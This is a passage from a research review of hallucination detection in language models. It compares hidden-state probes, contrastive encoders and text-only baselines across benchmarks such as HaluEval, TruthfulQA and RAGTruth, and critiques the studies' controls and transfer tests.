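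Across eleven fact-checking datasets, the method, which pairs claims from the same document, averaged an F1 of 79.1% with about 1% of the available labels. An ordinary classifier trained on roughly 16,000 labelled examples averaged 76.8%, and a version of the method that paired claims without regard to the document averaged 77.4%. More than 80% of the gain over the ordinary classifier comes from one dataset of news summaries, where F1 rose from 70.9% to 92.0%. Over the other ten, the method averaged 77.9% and the classifier 77.4%. On RAGTruth, pairing without regard to the document did slightly better than pairing within it, at 85.3% against 84.7%. The method used far fewer labels than the classifier, but these results are weak evidence that pairing claims from the same document helps.

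### Errors worded like correct answers

Text encoders also have a weakness that hidden states might make up for. Marín sorts hallucinations by their position in the space of a sentence encoder. Some stay close to the question and ignore the document. Others fall outside the region of plausible answers, for instance because they invent an institution. A third kind uses the same vocabulary and sentence structure as a correct answer, so simple distances should not be enough to detect it.

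To test this on errors that no language model had written, Marín asked one person without specialist knowledge to answer 212 questions from memory. The questions cover nine subjects, including programming, finance and medicine. Each false answer is paired with a correct one and is within 20% of its length. A pair counts as detected if the correct answer lies closer to the question than the false one, so guessing would score 50%.

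| Source of the false answers | Detected, range over four encoders |
|---|---|
| One person, from memory | 69–78% |
| Claude, on instruction, same questions | 73–76% |
| HaluEval, 500 pairs | 88–97% |

Marín concludes that detectors with high scores on HaluEval mostly recognise text written on instruction. The middle row counts against this, because Claude also wrote its false answers on instruction and they were about as hard to detect as the human ones. HaluEval's false answers simply differ more from the correct ones. With one of the encoders, the average cosine between the correct and false answers was 0.11 in HaluEval, 0.72 in the human pairs and 0.86 in Claude's.

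Detection varied widely by subject among the human pairs. It was 87.8% for subjects where false answers tended to borrow vocabulary from a neighbouring topic, such as describing the gene-editing tool CRISPR as a way to correct protein folding. It was only 56.9% for subjects where answers follow a fixed template, such as an explanation of a database command that uses the right terms but gives the wrong function. A hidden-state detector that did well on the second group would have to use information that these distances don't capture. Marín did not test such a detector, and the sample is small and reflects one person's habits.

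A text control needs to be trained on the labels, just as the detector is, because a control that only measures similarity can miss cues such as style. On TruthfulQA, the cosine between question and answer gave an AUROC of 0.365, which is worse than chance because the false answers lie closer to the questions. Logistic regression on the sentence embeddings reached 0.731, which Marín attributes to style, since the true answers are longer and more hedged.

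### One text score and 22 detectors

The largest attempt to measure the effect of wording is PARALLAX, in which Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested 22 detection methods using 12 language models and six datasets. They ran all 22 methods on Llama-3.3-70B, but used only four methods and two datasets for the other 11 models.

They divide the datasets into two groups. HaluEval, TruthfulQA, the medical dataset MedHallu and a legal dataset supply both the true and the hallucinated answer in advance. They say that in RAGTruth and HaluBench, a model responds freely and its responses are labelled afterwards. The table gives AUROC for some of the methods on Llama-3.3-70B. DRIFT, their own detector, averages the hidden states at four upper layers and applies logistic regression to the differences between layers. Their version of SAPLMA is a logistic regression on the last token. "Activation variance" measures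 how much the hidden states vary over ten sampled answers, and PRISM reads the hidden states after a prompt about truth.

| Method | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | MedHallu | Legal | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text score | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.77 | none given |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| HaloScope | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
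| INSIDE | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Activation variance | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| PRISM | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.39 |

Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that much of the field's apparent progress comes from how the benchmarks present their answers. On HaluEval, a text-only score outperformed DRIFT, and DRIFT's AUROC dropped sharply when the model wrote its own answers. They report that the text-only score was about 0.50 on freely generated data and that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth. Only supervised probes, such as DRIFT and SAPLMA, did consistently well on HaluBench.

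The published formula for the text score does not give each response its own score. It is the cosine similarity between the hallucinated and the reference answer, with each word weighted by its frequency in the answer and its rarity elsewhere, so "The mirror will shatter" and "The mirror will melt" would both receive the similarity between them. If both answers in every pair have the same score, the two classes have identical sets of scores, and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. If each answer were instead compared with the reference, the true answer would match itself perfectly, and the AUROC would be 1.0 on any dataset of this kind, not 0.69 as on TruthfulQA. Some unstated rule must turn the similarity into a score per response, and without it no one can reproduce the 0.98.

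The conclusion about HaluEval still holds despite this problem, because Marín found much the same thing with a clearly defined measure. The cosine similarity between question and answer embeddings from an ordinary sentence encoder reached an AUROC of 0.941 on 10,000 HaluEval questions.

The description of the prompts is also puzzling. According to Hussain and Kantarcioglu, the first four datasets present the correct and the hallucinated answer in the same prompt, and their diagram shows each answer with its label. Other detection studies join one answer at a time to the question, as Li, Patel and colleagues did with TruthfulQA. If a prompt contained both answers with their labels, a detector would only need to find which one matched the response. Yet SAPLMA scored only 0.54 on HaluEval. Two methods that both apply logistic regression to concatenated hidden states scored 0.48 and 0.95 there,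 so their inputs or implementations must have differed in ways the description omits. A flaw that depends on showing both answers would not affect studies that show one, but differences in wording between true and false answers would affect both kinds of study.

DRIFT's AUROC is also inconsistent across tables. It is 0.96, 0.91 or 0.64 on HaluEval and 0.55, 0.89 or 0.40 on MedHallu. Some of these values may come from different runs.

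### What the HaluBench and RAGTruth results mean

The 0.91 on HaluBench is the best result in PARALLAX for detection from hidden states, but wording may explain much of it. Marín lists HaluBench among the benchmarks whose false answers a language model wrote on request, and part of it comes from HaluEval. The answers would therefore be supplied rather than freely generated. The main results give a text score of 0.77 on HaluBench, but the diagram shows about 0.50 for both datasets in the second group. No text score is reported for RAGTruth, so no published number supports the 0.50.

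DRIFT's AUROC on HaluBench also hardly changed when Hussain and Kantarcioglu cut the training set to 20 responses, and a model with four billion parameters did nearly as well as one with 70 billion (0.90 against 0.91). A feature that can be learned from 20 responses is probably coarse. It could be a real mismatch between answer and document, or just a difference in format between the datasets that make up HaluBench.

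Hidden-state probes on Llama-3.3-70B do about as well on TruthfulQA as a trained text classifier. SAPLMA scored 0.751 and DRIFT 0.729, compared with 0.731 for Marín's logistic regression on sentence embeddings. The splits may differ, so small gaps mean little. But SAPLMA scored 0.874 with Qwen2.5-72B, and style alone seems unlikely to explain a lead that large.

The near-chance results on RAGTruth need the opposite correction because they understate what detectors can do. Two of the scores in the table, 0.78 and 0.39, fall outside the stated range. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained on at most 400 RAGTruth responses, while DRIFT has 49,164 input features. Llama-3.3-70B also wrote none of the responses that the RAGTruth annotators labelled, so these too are supplied answers for this model.

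In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) obtained very different results with 15,090 training responses. They ran four language models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on source texts and other models' responses. They averaged each response's hidden states at a middle layer, reduced the average to 512 dimensions and applied logistic regression. AUROC on the 2,700 test responses ranged from 0.879 to 0.894. Without the reduction or stronger regularisation, it ranged from 0.786 to 0.851, although the largest probe fitted its training responses almost perfectly.

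The most useful comparison for RAGTruth is with LettuceDetect, a text encoder with 396 million parameters that marks unsupported words. It scored 0.864 on the same test responses. The best probe scored 0.030 higher (95% confidence interval 0.015 to 0.045), and averaging the two detectors' scores for each response gave 0.924. The hidden states therefore contain usable information that this text encoder misses, though most of the ranking is possible from the text alone.

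Part of every pooled score on RAGTruth comes from an even simpler cue, the identity of the model that wrote the response. GPT-4 hallucinated in 9.3% of its test responses and Mistral-7B in 55.8%. Ranking the responses only by their model's hallucination rate would give an AUROC of about 0.72, so a detector gains a great deal from recognising a model's style. Within single models, the best probe averaged 0.857 and LettuceDetect 0.826. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* likewise traces much of the reported performance on RAGTruth to a spurious correlation in the data.

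The models in Rathmayr and colleagues' study only read the responses, so their hidden states can't show what happened inside the model that made the error. In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) tried to locate the token where a hallucination begins. They found that the hidden states of another model, even a smaller one, can work as well as or better than those of the model that wrote the response. High scores from a model's own hidden states may therefore also come from reading the finished text.

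### What hidden states add to the output

A researcher can measure how much the hidden states improve a detector that already uses everything else, instead of comparing two detectors. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) built a baseline from the prompt, the response text, its length and format, the token probabilities and the agreement between sampled answers, then added one score based on hidden states. In their first task, a model names the catalogue identifier of a software weakness or attack technique, and the answer counts as wrong if the identifier does not exist. The second task consists of multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity.

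| Task and model | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 |
| Identifiers, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 |

On the identifier task, hidden states perform very well alone but add at most 0.004 to the baseline. The identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.983 with Qwen, partly because the same identifiers could appear in training and test data. On multiple choice, the hidden states are weaker alone but add more. Part of this gain arose because the baseline left out the full explanation that Llama usually gives for its choice. When Li, Ma and Wang included it, the gain fell from 0.060 to 0.039, which is still well above zero.

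Adding hidden states can even make a detector worse. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports scores of 0.770 to 0.833 for 33 features that need no access to the model's internals, and 0.748 to 0.793 after adding 16,384 hidden-state coordinates. The coordinates came from four evenly spaced layers, so the experiment may have missed the best one. Here too, the detector had to pick out a few useful features from thousands of noisy ones.

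### Controls for a contrastive encoder

A contrastive encoder trained on hidden states should first beat a text encoder trained with the same loss, pairs, data split and amount of tuning. The difference needs a confidence interval computed on the same test responses. BERT or RoBERTa can serve as the text encoder, but a second comparison should use the hidden states of another language model of similar size that did not generate the responses. If the original encoder beats RoBERTa but not the second baseline, its advantage probably comes from a better representation of the text. Only a lead over both would suggest that the generating model's hidden states contain useful information that the other model's do not.

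Length needs a separate check because it is an easy cue. In *The Illusion of Progress*, length alone reached an average AUROC of 0.671 on three question-answering datasets with Llama, almost as high as one of the hidden-state methods (0.678). Rathmayr and colleagues found a similar 0.664 on RAGTruth, but it ranged from 0.515 on summaries to 0.712 on question answering. They divided the test responses into ten bands by length and compared responses only within a band. The best probe's AUROC fell from 0.894 to 0.881, so length explains little of its performance. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) used four bands, and its detector scored between 0.955 and 0.980 in each. Lee and colleagues also controlled for length in their mean-shift study.

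The last control is to retrain the encoder on shuffled labels, which should lower its AUROC on unseen questions to about 0.5. Hussain and Kantarcioglu instead kept their trained probes fixed and shuffled only the test labels, which gives an average AUROC of about 0.5 for any detector. With paired answers, the researcher can randomly swap the two labels within each question, which keeps the topics and class sizes unchanged. An encoder that passes this test may still rely on wording, because one that learned length from the real labels will also fall to about 0.5 when retrained on random labels.

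## Comparisons with a linear probe

An encoder that beats every text-only control may still gain nothing from contrastive training, because logistic regression on the same hidden states might do just as well. Comparing the two holds the text, labels and language model fixed, so any difference in performance must come from how each detector uses the hidden states.

For this comparison to be fair, the probe needs regularisation, usually a penalty on large weights. Otherwise, a probe with thousands of weights will fit chance patterns in its training set. In Rathmayr and colleagues' RAGTruth experiments, unrestrained probes scored 0.087 to 0.202 lower on test responses than on training responses. Reducing the hidden states to 512 dimensions cut this gap to between 0.009 and 0.013, and a stronger penalty on the weights worked about as well.

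### The mean-shift study

In the most detailed comparison, Lee and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on supplied answers: 4,135 from TruthfulQA, 20,000 from the dialogue part of HaluEval and 5,848 from FaithDial, a set of conversations based on given texts. They used the last token's hidden state as the response vector. The scores below are averages over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

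| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mean-shift direction alone | 0.834 |
| Mean-shift direction and four others | 0.891 |
| Shrinkage discriminant analysis | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression without a penalty | 0.928 |
| Regularised logistic regression | 0.952 |

Shrinkage discriminant analysis uses the weights Σ⁻¹(μₕ − μₜ), but first replaces the estimated covariance matrix Σ with (1 − *a*)Σ + *as*²*I*, where *s*² is the average variance, *I* is the identity matrix and *a* lies between 0 and 1. This replacement keeps directions with very small estimated variances from receiving very large weights.

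The analysis closes about 73% of the gap between the mean-shift direction and regularised regression (0.086 of 0.118). Most of the probe's advantage over the raw direction therefore seems to come from accounting for the covariance, which a contrastive encoder can also learn to do.

Length does not explain these scores. Length alone gave an AUROC of 0.511 to 0.610, and removing its effect changed the probe's score by at most 0.003. Probes trained on random labels scored 0.500. But Lee and colleagues did not train a text encoder on the same labels, so other features of the wording may contribute. They also do not mention keeping all answers to a question in the same fold. TruthfulQA has about five answers per question, so a probe may have seen other answers to a test question during training.

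### Twelve alternatives and two contrastive methods

Lee and colleagues also designed twelve more elaborate detectors, none of which beat regularised regression. Most compute features such as changes between layers and pass them to logistic regression, and a few train a neural network. Eleven scored between 0.680 and 0.890. The twelfth has no score within a single dataset because it aligns the hidden states of two datasets.

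None of the alternatives uses a contrastive loss, so their failure is weak evidence about contrastive training. One result also suggests that they were poorly tuned. Logistic regression scored 0.870 on the joined hidden states of three layers, at a quarter, half and three quarters of the model's depth, but 0.910, 0.941 and 0.934 on the same layers individually. A probe on the joined states could ignore two of the layers, so a score below all three points to overfitting or an unsuitable regularization penalty.

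Two published methods in the study are closer to a contrastive encoder. The first is cross-layer attention probing (CLAP), which combines information from all layers. Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues introduced it in *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*. Lee and colleagues say their version has a supervised contrastive loss and a classifier. This version averaged 0.928, compared with 0.952 for regression on the best single layer.

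This is the study's most direct evidence on contrastive training, but it is weak. The published CLAP uses ordinary cross-entropy, and Lee and colleagues did not compare the network with and without the contrastive loss. They also trained CLAP on two thirds of the data in each round but the probes on four fifths.

The second method is the Truthfulness Separator Vector, which trains with a softmax over two prototypes. It scored 0.812 on TruthfulQA, while the best-layer probe scored 0.940. Park and colleagues designed the vector for a model's own answers and for a few dozen labels extended with pseudo-labels. Lee and colleagues applied it to supplied answers, and the probe trained on about 3,300 labelled answers. The gap therefore reflects differences in method, amount of supervision and kind of answer. Lee and colleagues note that they used the vector outside its intended setting, and they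 do not dispute its published results.

### Removing the difference between the means

To test whether the mean-shift direction is necessary, Lee and colleagues removed it from every hidden state and trained logistic regression again. AUROC fell to 0.499. They treat this as evidence about the geometry of hallucination, but the result follows from algebra and would occur with any data.

Let δ = μₕ − μₜ be the difference between the class means, and let δ̂ be the same vector rescaled to length one. Removing the direction replaces each hidden state *x* with *x* − (δ̂·*x*)δ̂. The difference between the new class means is

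δ − (δ̂·δ)δ̂ = δ − δ = 0.

Now consider a probe whose weights are all zero. It gives every response the same probability of being hallucinated, and the best choice for that probability is the hallucinated share of the training data, π = *N*ₕ/*N*. With *y* = 1 for hallucinated responses and 0 for true ones, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is

Σᵢ (π − *y*ᵢ)*x*ᵢ = π*N*μ − *N*ₕμₕ = *N*ₕ(μ − μₕ),

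where μ is the mean of all responses. Once the class means coincide, μ equals μₕ and the gradient is zero. A penalty on squared weights also has a gradient of zero at this point. The loss of logistic regression is convex, so a point with zero gradient is a minimum. The best probe therefore gives every response the same score, and its AUROC is 0.5.

The test can mislead because it gives the same result whether the removed direction is a good detector or a poor one. In the earlier two-coordinate example, projection onto the mean-shift direction (2, 2) gave an AUROC of only 0.61. Removing that direction still reduces logistic regression to an AUROC of 0.5, because what remains, the difference between the two coordinates, has the same average in both classes.

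It also misses differences that a linear probe cannot use. In the earlier example, two hallucinated clusters lie on opposite sides of the true responses, and the class means coincide even before the removal. Training a neural probe after the removal would have tested for such differences, but Lee and colleagues report only logistic regression.

### Linear and neural probes

A comparison on the full hidden states gives better evidence for linearity. Lee and colleagues trained a neural probe with one intermediate layer of 256 units on the best layer for each combination of model and dataset. This probe could have outperformed the linear one by using curved boundaries, several clusters or differences in spread. Its AUROC was within 0.002 of the linear probe's in all nine combinations, and both probes averaged 0.952.

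This matters for contrastive encoders because any advantage they have over a linear probe would come mainly from their non-linear steps. Mir's encoder also has one intermediate layer of 256 units, so a similar encoder is unlikely to do much better than a linear probe on these datasets. The evidence is not conclusive, since the neural probe was trained with cross-entropy and may have missed structure that training with another objective would reveal.

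Aiersilan found similar results in models with weights compressed to four bits, using answers supplied by four datasets. The neural probe had intermediate layers of 256 and 64 units. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the two probes differed by at most 0.010 in AUROC. The largest difference was on TruthfulQA with Qwen, where the linear probe scored 0.915 and the neural probe scored 0.925. But each test set had only about 80 answers, so an AUROC near 0.91 has a standard error of roughly 0.03, and small differences would be hard to detect.

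On the template statements, the neural probe was clearly more accurate than the linear probe, for example 98.8% against 93.3% with Llama. Both had an AUROC of 1.00, so the linear probe ranked the answers equally well, and a better cut-off would have removed most of the difference.

The results in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (Liang and Wang, 2025) appear to be a counterexample. Liang and Wang scored individual tokens in long answers, using labels from a Claude model with web search. They report an AUROC of 0.953 for a neural probe and 0.902 for a linear one on the LongFact dataset, with answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Lee and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the difference in tasks.

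Another possible explanation is a copying error, because each probe's published AUROC equals its accuracy to four decimal places. Liang and Wang also report the share of hallucinated tokens each probe detected at a false-positive rate of 10%, which was 70.2% for the neural probe and 68.9% for the linear one. If the scores were normally distributed with equal variance, these values would correspond to AUROCs of about 0.900 and 0.895. The neural probe's loss also has extra terms for whole passages and for sparsity, so even a real gain might not come from non-linearity.

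### Combining layers on the model's own answers

Suresh and colleagues designed CLAP for a model's own answers. It takes the last token's hidden state at every layer and reduces each to 128 numbers. A small transformer processes these vectors as a sequence, with attention weights that can differ between answers, and a linear classifier produces the score. They tested it on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require reasoning. They labelled answers to the first two by word overlap and to the third by the final yes or no. The table gives average AUROC when the model always picked its most probable next token.

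| Language model | Linear probe, last layer | Neural probe, last layer | CLAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.777 | 0.772 | 0.781 |
| Alpaca-7B | 0.852 | 0.858 | 0.866 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.884 | 0.882 | 0.885 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.702 | 0.712 | 0.727 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.661 | 0.665 | 0.681 |

CLAP beat the linear probe by 0.001 to 0.025, but that probe used only the last layer. In the mean-shift study, moving from the last layer to the best one raised logistic regression's AUROC from 0.918 to 0.952, a larger gain than any in the table. A linear classifier on the joined hidden states of all layers is a fairer baseline, and Suresh and colleagues trained one for Llama-7B. It scored 0.831 on TriviaQA and 0.871 on Natural Questions, slightly above CLAP's 0.820 and 0.866.

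CLAP may have more of an advantage on unfamiliar data. Over twenty pairs of different training and test sets, its AUROC was 1.3 to 3.6% higher than that of a probe on the layer that performed best in validation for four of the five models, and 1.6% lower for the other.

In a second experiment, Suresh and colleagues used additional answers sampled at random for each question and found that the composition of the training batches mattered far more than the choice of detector. With Llama-7B, putting all answers to a question in the same batch raised the linear probe's average from 0.775 to 0.888 and CLAP's from 0.813 to 0.899. But neither loss compares the answers in a batch, and the optimum of logistic regression does not depend on how the data are divided into batches. The linear probe's gain of 0.113 therefore suggests that at least one of the two linear probes was far from its optimum, and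 a fully trained probe might have matched CLAP.

Suresh and colleagues want CLAP to distinguish true from hallucinated answers to the same question, but an AUROC pooled over all questions does not measure this. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* recommends also reporting a within-question AUROC, which compares only answers to the same question. Suppose a detector scores all four answers to a hard question 0.8 and all four answers to an easy question 0.2. If three answers to the hard question and one answer to the easy question are hallucinated, the pooled AUROC is 0.75, counting ties as half. The within-question AUROC is 0.5, because the detector's scores reflect only which question is harder.

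*Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain for complex detectors. LLaMA-2-7B answered questions from SQuAD v2, which pairs each question with a passage that may not contain the answer. Mistral-7B-Instruct labelled the answers without human checks. All the detectors were trained with cross-entropy, and the table gives their AUROC on 5,000 test answers.

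| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Neural probe on the average over all layers and tokens | 0.744 |
| Separate neural probe for each layer, outputs added | 0.807 |
| Transformer over all layers and tokens together | 0.849 |
| Transformer within each layer, then another across layers | 0.858 |

Keeping the layers separate accounts for more than half of the improvement from 0.744 to 0.858, even though the detector that does this cannot model interactions between layers. The simplest probe overfitted badly. It scored 0.953 on the data used for development, compared with 0.895 for the best transformer, so a lack of capacity does not explain its low test score. Salehmohamed and colleagues did not test regularised logistic regression on a single layer. Without that baseline, the results show that averaging over everything loses information, but not that detection requires a transformer.

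### From one dataset to another

Lee and colleagues limit their conclusions to supplied answers, and a small pilot supports their caution. They applied the mean-shift direction from supplied TruthfulQA answers to 817 answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had generated, 370 of them hallucinated. The AUROC was 0.477, slightly below chance, whereas the best probe on supplied answers had scored 0.943. The cosine between the mean-shift directions for supplied and generated answers was −0.095.

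The pilot tested only the raw direction, which is weaker than regularised regression even on supplied answers. It also reported no score for a detector trained on the generated answers. This direction did not transfer to the generated answers, but another might separate true from hallucinated answers of both kinds.

Mean-shift directions also differ between datasets. The absolute cosine similarity between them averaged about 0.12, compared with about 0.013 for random directions in a space of this size. With Mistral, probes trained on one dataset and then adapted with 500 labelled examples from another had an average AUROC of 0.703, compared with 0.931 for probes trained on the target dataset. Lee and colleagues call this rapid recovery, but they do not compare the adapted probes with probes trained only on the 500 examples.

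They suggest that each dataset contains a different type of hallucination with its own direction. As evidence, they split TruthfulQA into two halves with different subject categories and found a cosine of 0.849 between the halves' mean-shift directions. But the halves also share a format, labelling rule and writing style. If the mean-shift direction depended mainly on these features, the cosine would also be high within TruthfulQA and low between datasets.

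Lee and colleagues also added the mean-shift direction to the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B at layer 18 while the model answered multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. The share of correct choices varied by 0.058 across the strengths they tried, or about 47 of the 817 questions. Pushing away from the hallucinated class gave a higher share than any of ten random directions, and pushing towards it gave a lower share than all ten. Adding the weights of the logistic regression instead had almost no effect, with the share staying between 0.325 and 0.330, although these weights detect hallucinated answers much better than the mean-shift direction does. The direction that detects best is therefore not necessarily the one that most affects the model's choices, though the experiment covered only one model and one dataset.

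### Where an encoder could still help

With very few labels, logistic regression has too many weights to estimate well. Lee and colleagues compared it with partial least squares, which reduces the hidden state to a few directions that vary with the label. With three directions, partial least squares did better on 200 or fewer labelled answers, but logistic regression did better at 500. An encoder could help in the same way if it restricted what the detector can learn. However, partial least squares gained its advantage from a small linear projection, without a contrastive loss or any non-linear steps.

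A detector can also use several layers, which avoids having to choose one in advance. LayerMix, a simple detector of this kind by Lee and colleagues, picks the five best layers by cross-validation within the training data, trains a regularised probe on each and averages their outputs. It scored 0.954, against 0.952 for the best single layer and 0.928 for their version of CLAP. To do better, an encoder would have to find interactions between layers that this average misses, and the SQuAD experiment does not show whether such interactions matter for a model's own answers.

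The need for an encoder is clearest when one detector has to serve several language models, because a probe with 4,096 weights cannot process a hidden state with 3,584 coordinates. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* proposes a method called LOTUS that gives every model's responses the same format. It first summarises the tokens at nine layers, for example by the largest value of each coordinate, which gives a table *X* with one row per layer. It then computes

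*G* = *U*ᵀ*XV*,

where *U* combines the nine layers into five and *V* combines the thousands of coordinates into 64. Both matrices come from unlabelled responses. Three such summaries give 896 numbers for any model, and a random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees, learns from them.

Even when encodings from two models have the same size, their coordinates may not have the same meaning. LOTUS orders its directions by how much the responses vary along them, so the tenth direction in Llama need not correspond to the tenth in Qwen. A contrastive loss could address this by pulling together the encodings of the same response from different models, while pushing apart those of true and hallucinated responses.

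Rathmayr and colleagues avoid the problem by having one observer model read every response. One linear probe on the observer's hidden states worked for responses from six language models, and leaving a model out of the training data lowered AUROC by about 0.02. To be worth using, a shared encoder would have to outperform this simpler method or allow an analysis that an observer doesn't, such as finding what several models' own hidden states have in common when the models make the same error.

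## Tests on new subjects, phrasings and kinds of falsehood

Users will ask questions unlike those in a detector's training set. Transfer tests measure how much performance a detector loses on such questions. A test can change the dataset or subject, for example from trivia to medicine. It can change the wording, so that a detector trained on "The city of Paris is in France" has to judge "The city of Paris is not in Australia". It can also change the kind of falsehood, for example from a factual mistake to an answer that a model gives to please its user. Many tests change more than one of these at once, which makes failures hard to explain.

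Park and colleagues' separator vector, which uses a contrastive loss, did well when trained on TruthfulQA and tested on TriviaQA. The experiments below tested linear probes, random forests and neural networks trained as ordinary classifiers, not contrastive encoders. Their results still matter here because contrastive encoders learn from the same hidden states and labels. When a probe fails on changed data, a new probe can be trained on that data. If the new probe also fails, an encoder will probably do poorly too. If it succeeds, the old probe learned the wrong feature from its training examples, and a different choice of training pairs might prevent this.

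### The task as a shortcut in RAGTruth

RAGTruth combines three tasks: answering questions, summarising news, and describing a business from structured data (JSON). In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska and colleagues found a strong correlation between the task and the hallucination label. In the test responses from Llama-2-7B, 82% of the business descriptions contain a hallucination, compared with 35% of the answers and 34% of the summaries.

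They therefore tried a rule that labels every business description as hallucinated and every other response as true. With 150 test responses per task, the rule correctly labels 123 of the 226 hallucinated responses (54.4%) and 197 of the 224 true ones (87.9%). The AUROC of a yes-or-no rule is the average of these two shares, here 0.712. The table compares the rule with SAPLMA and with ReDeEP, a detector that combines the model's attention to the source text with the influence of its feed-forward layers on the next word.

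| Detector | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task rule | 0.712 | 0.809 | 0.728 |
| SAPLMA | 0.704 | 0.803 | 0.709 |
| ReDeEP, better of two versions | 0.746 | 0.824 | 0.752 |

The rule beats SAPLMA with all three models and comes within 0.034 of ReDeEP, although it does not use the response. ReDeEP does much worse within single tasks. One version of it scored 0.732 on all Llama-2-7B responses, but 0.636 on answers, 0.577 on summaries and 0.395 on business descriptions. Hidden states make the shortcut easy to learn, since logistic regression on the last layer identified the JSON task with an AUROC of 1.0.

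A contrastive encoder could learn the same shortcut. Business descriptions make up more than half of the hallucinated responses but only 12% of the true ones, so an encoder could lower its loss by moving all business descriptions to one place. To prevent this, the loss should push apart only pairs from the same task, and the pairs it pulls together should include responses from different tasks.

### Why transfer fails in one study and succeeds in others

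Dubanowska and colleagues also trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on Llama-2-7B's answers to SQuAD questions, using another language model's labels for the answers. Logistic regression scored 0.514, a random forest 0.503, ReDeEP 0.516 and SAPLMA 0.552. When trained on SQuAD, logistic regression scored 0.686 on SQuAD and 0.448 on RAGTruth.

Part of this failure may come from the cut-off. The published AUROC of logistic regression usually equals its average recall over the two classes, which happens when AUROC is computed from yes-or-no labels instead of scores. On SQuAD, the transferred probe had an F1 of 0.33, which suggests that it gave nearly every answer the same label. An AUROC computed from such labels would be close to 0.5 even if the scores ranked the answers well. SAPLMA's results do not show this pattern, so its 0.552 probably reflects a real failure to rank the answers.

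There was also little signal to transfer. When the researchers trained logistic regression on one RAGTruth task at a time, it scored only 0.556 to 0.601 on the same task and 0.446 to 0.560 on the others.

*DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports much better transfer. Its detector is a small transformer that processes the hidden states of one layer. It has the same name as the detector in PARALLAX but is a different method. Qwen2.5-7B answered questions from memory, and GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference. The questions came from four datasets: TriviaQA, NQ-Open, WebQuestions (questions about people, places and other entities) and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on professional and academic subjects). The researchers fixed the layer at 19 of 28 to avoid tuning it on the target dataset. When they trained the detector on one dataset and tested it on another, AUROC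 ranged from about 0.75 to 0.93.

A second version of this detector used only the question's hidden states, before the model had written any answer. Most of its transfer scores were between 0.72 and 0.88. Such a detector gives every answer to a question the same score, so its within-question AUROC is always 0.5. Much of the signal that transfers therefore indicates that the model is likely to get a question wrong, perhaps because the subject is obscure. This signal can help decide when to consult a stronger model, but it cannot distinguish a true answer from a false one to the same question. Bhatnagar and colleagues note that the method cannot detect errors that the model learned from incorrect training data or made while reasoning.

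*Beyond Token Probes* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca et al., 2025) introduces ACT-ViT, a detector that serves several language models at once. It treats the hidden states of all layers and tokens like the pixels of an image and shrinks them to a grid of fixed size. A separate matrix for each language model maps its hidden states into a common space, and a transformer shared by all the models classifies the result. ACT-ViT thus provides a shared encoder, which a linear probe cannot, and is trained without a contrastive loss. Training on all 15 combinations of three language models and five datasets together raised AUROC by an average of 0.011 over training a separate detector for each combination.

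The researchers trained ACT-ViT on 14 of 15 combinations of dataset and language model and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each combination. It beat the best score based on word probabilities in 13 of the 15 cases, by up to 0.37. But the training data still included the other two language models' answers to the held-out dataset. When that dataset was HotpotQA, the training data also included the same model's answers to HotpotQA questions with supporting passages. The test therefore shows that a detector can apply what it has learned about a dataset from some language models to another, which is easier than handling a dataset it has never seen. In a follow-up, the researchers held out Mistral-7B's HotpotQA answers, then adjusted only Mistral's matrix using about 1,000 of them with labels. ACT-ViT then outperformed a conventional probe trained on 10,000.

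In a separate test, Bar-Shalom and colleagues left one language model out of the training data, then kept the shared transformer fixed and trained only the new model's matrix. This combination beat the best conventional probe in 13 of 15 cases, but training the matrix required labelled answers from the new model on each target dataset.

These findings are compatible because some tests changed more than others. In the *DRIFT* experiments, the model always answered from memory and GPT-4o always supplied the labels. RAGTruth has mostly long responses in which people marked unsupported words, while SQuAD has short answers that a model labelled by comparing them with a reference. RAGTruth also has less data, with about 2,500 training responses per language model, while the *DRIFT* datasets have between 5,800 and 31,300 labelled answers from Qwen.

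### Removing the question's direction

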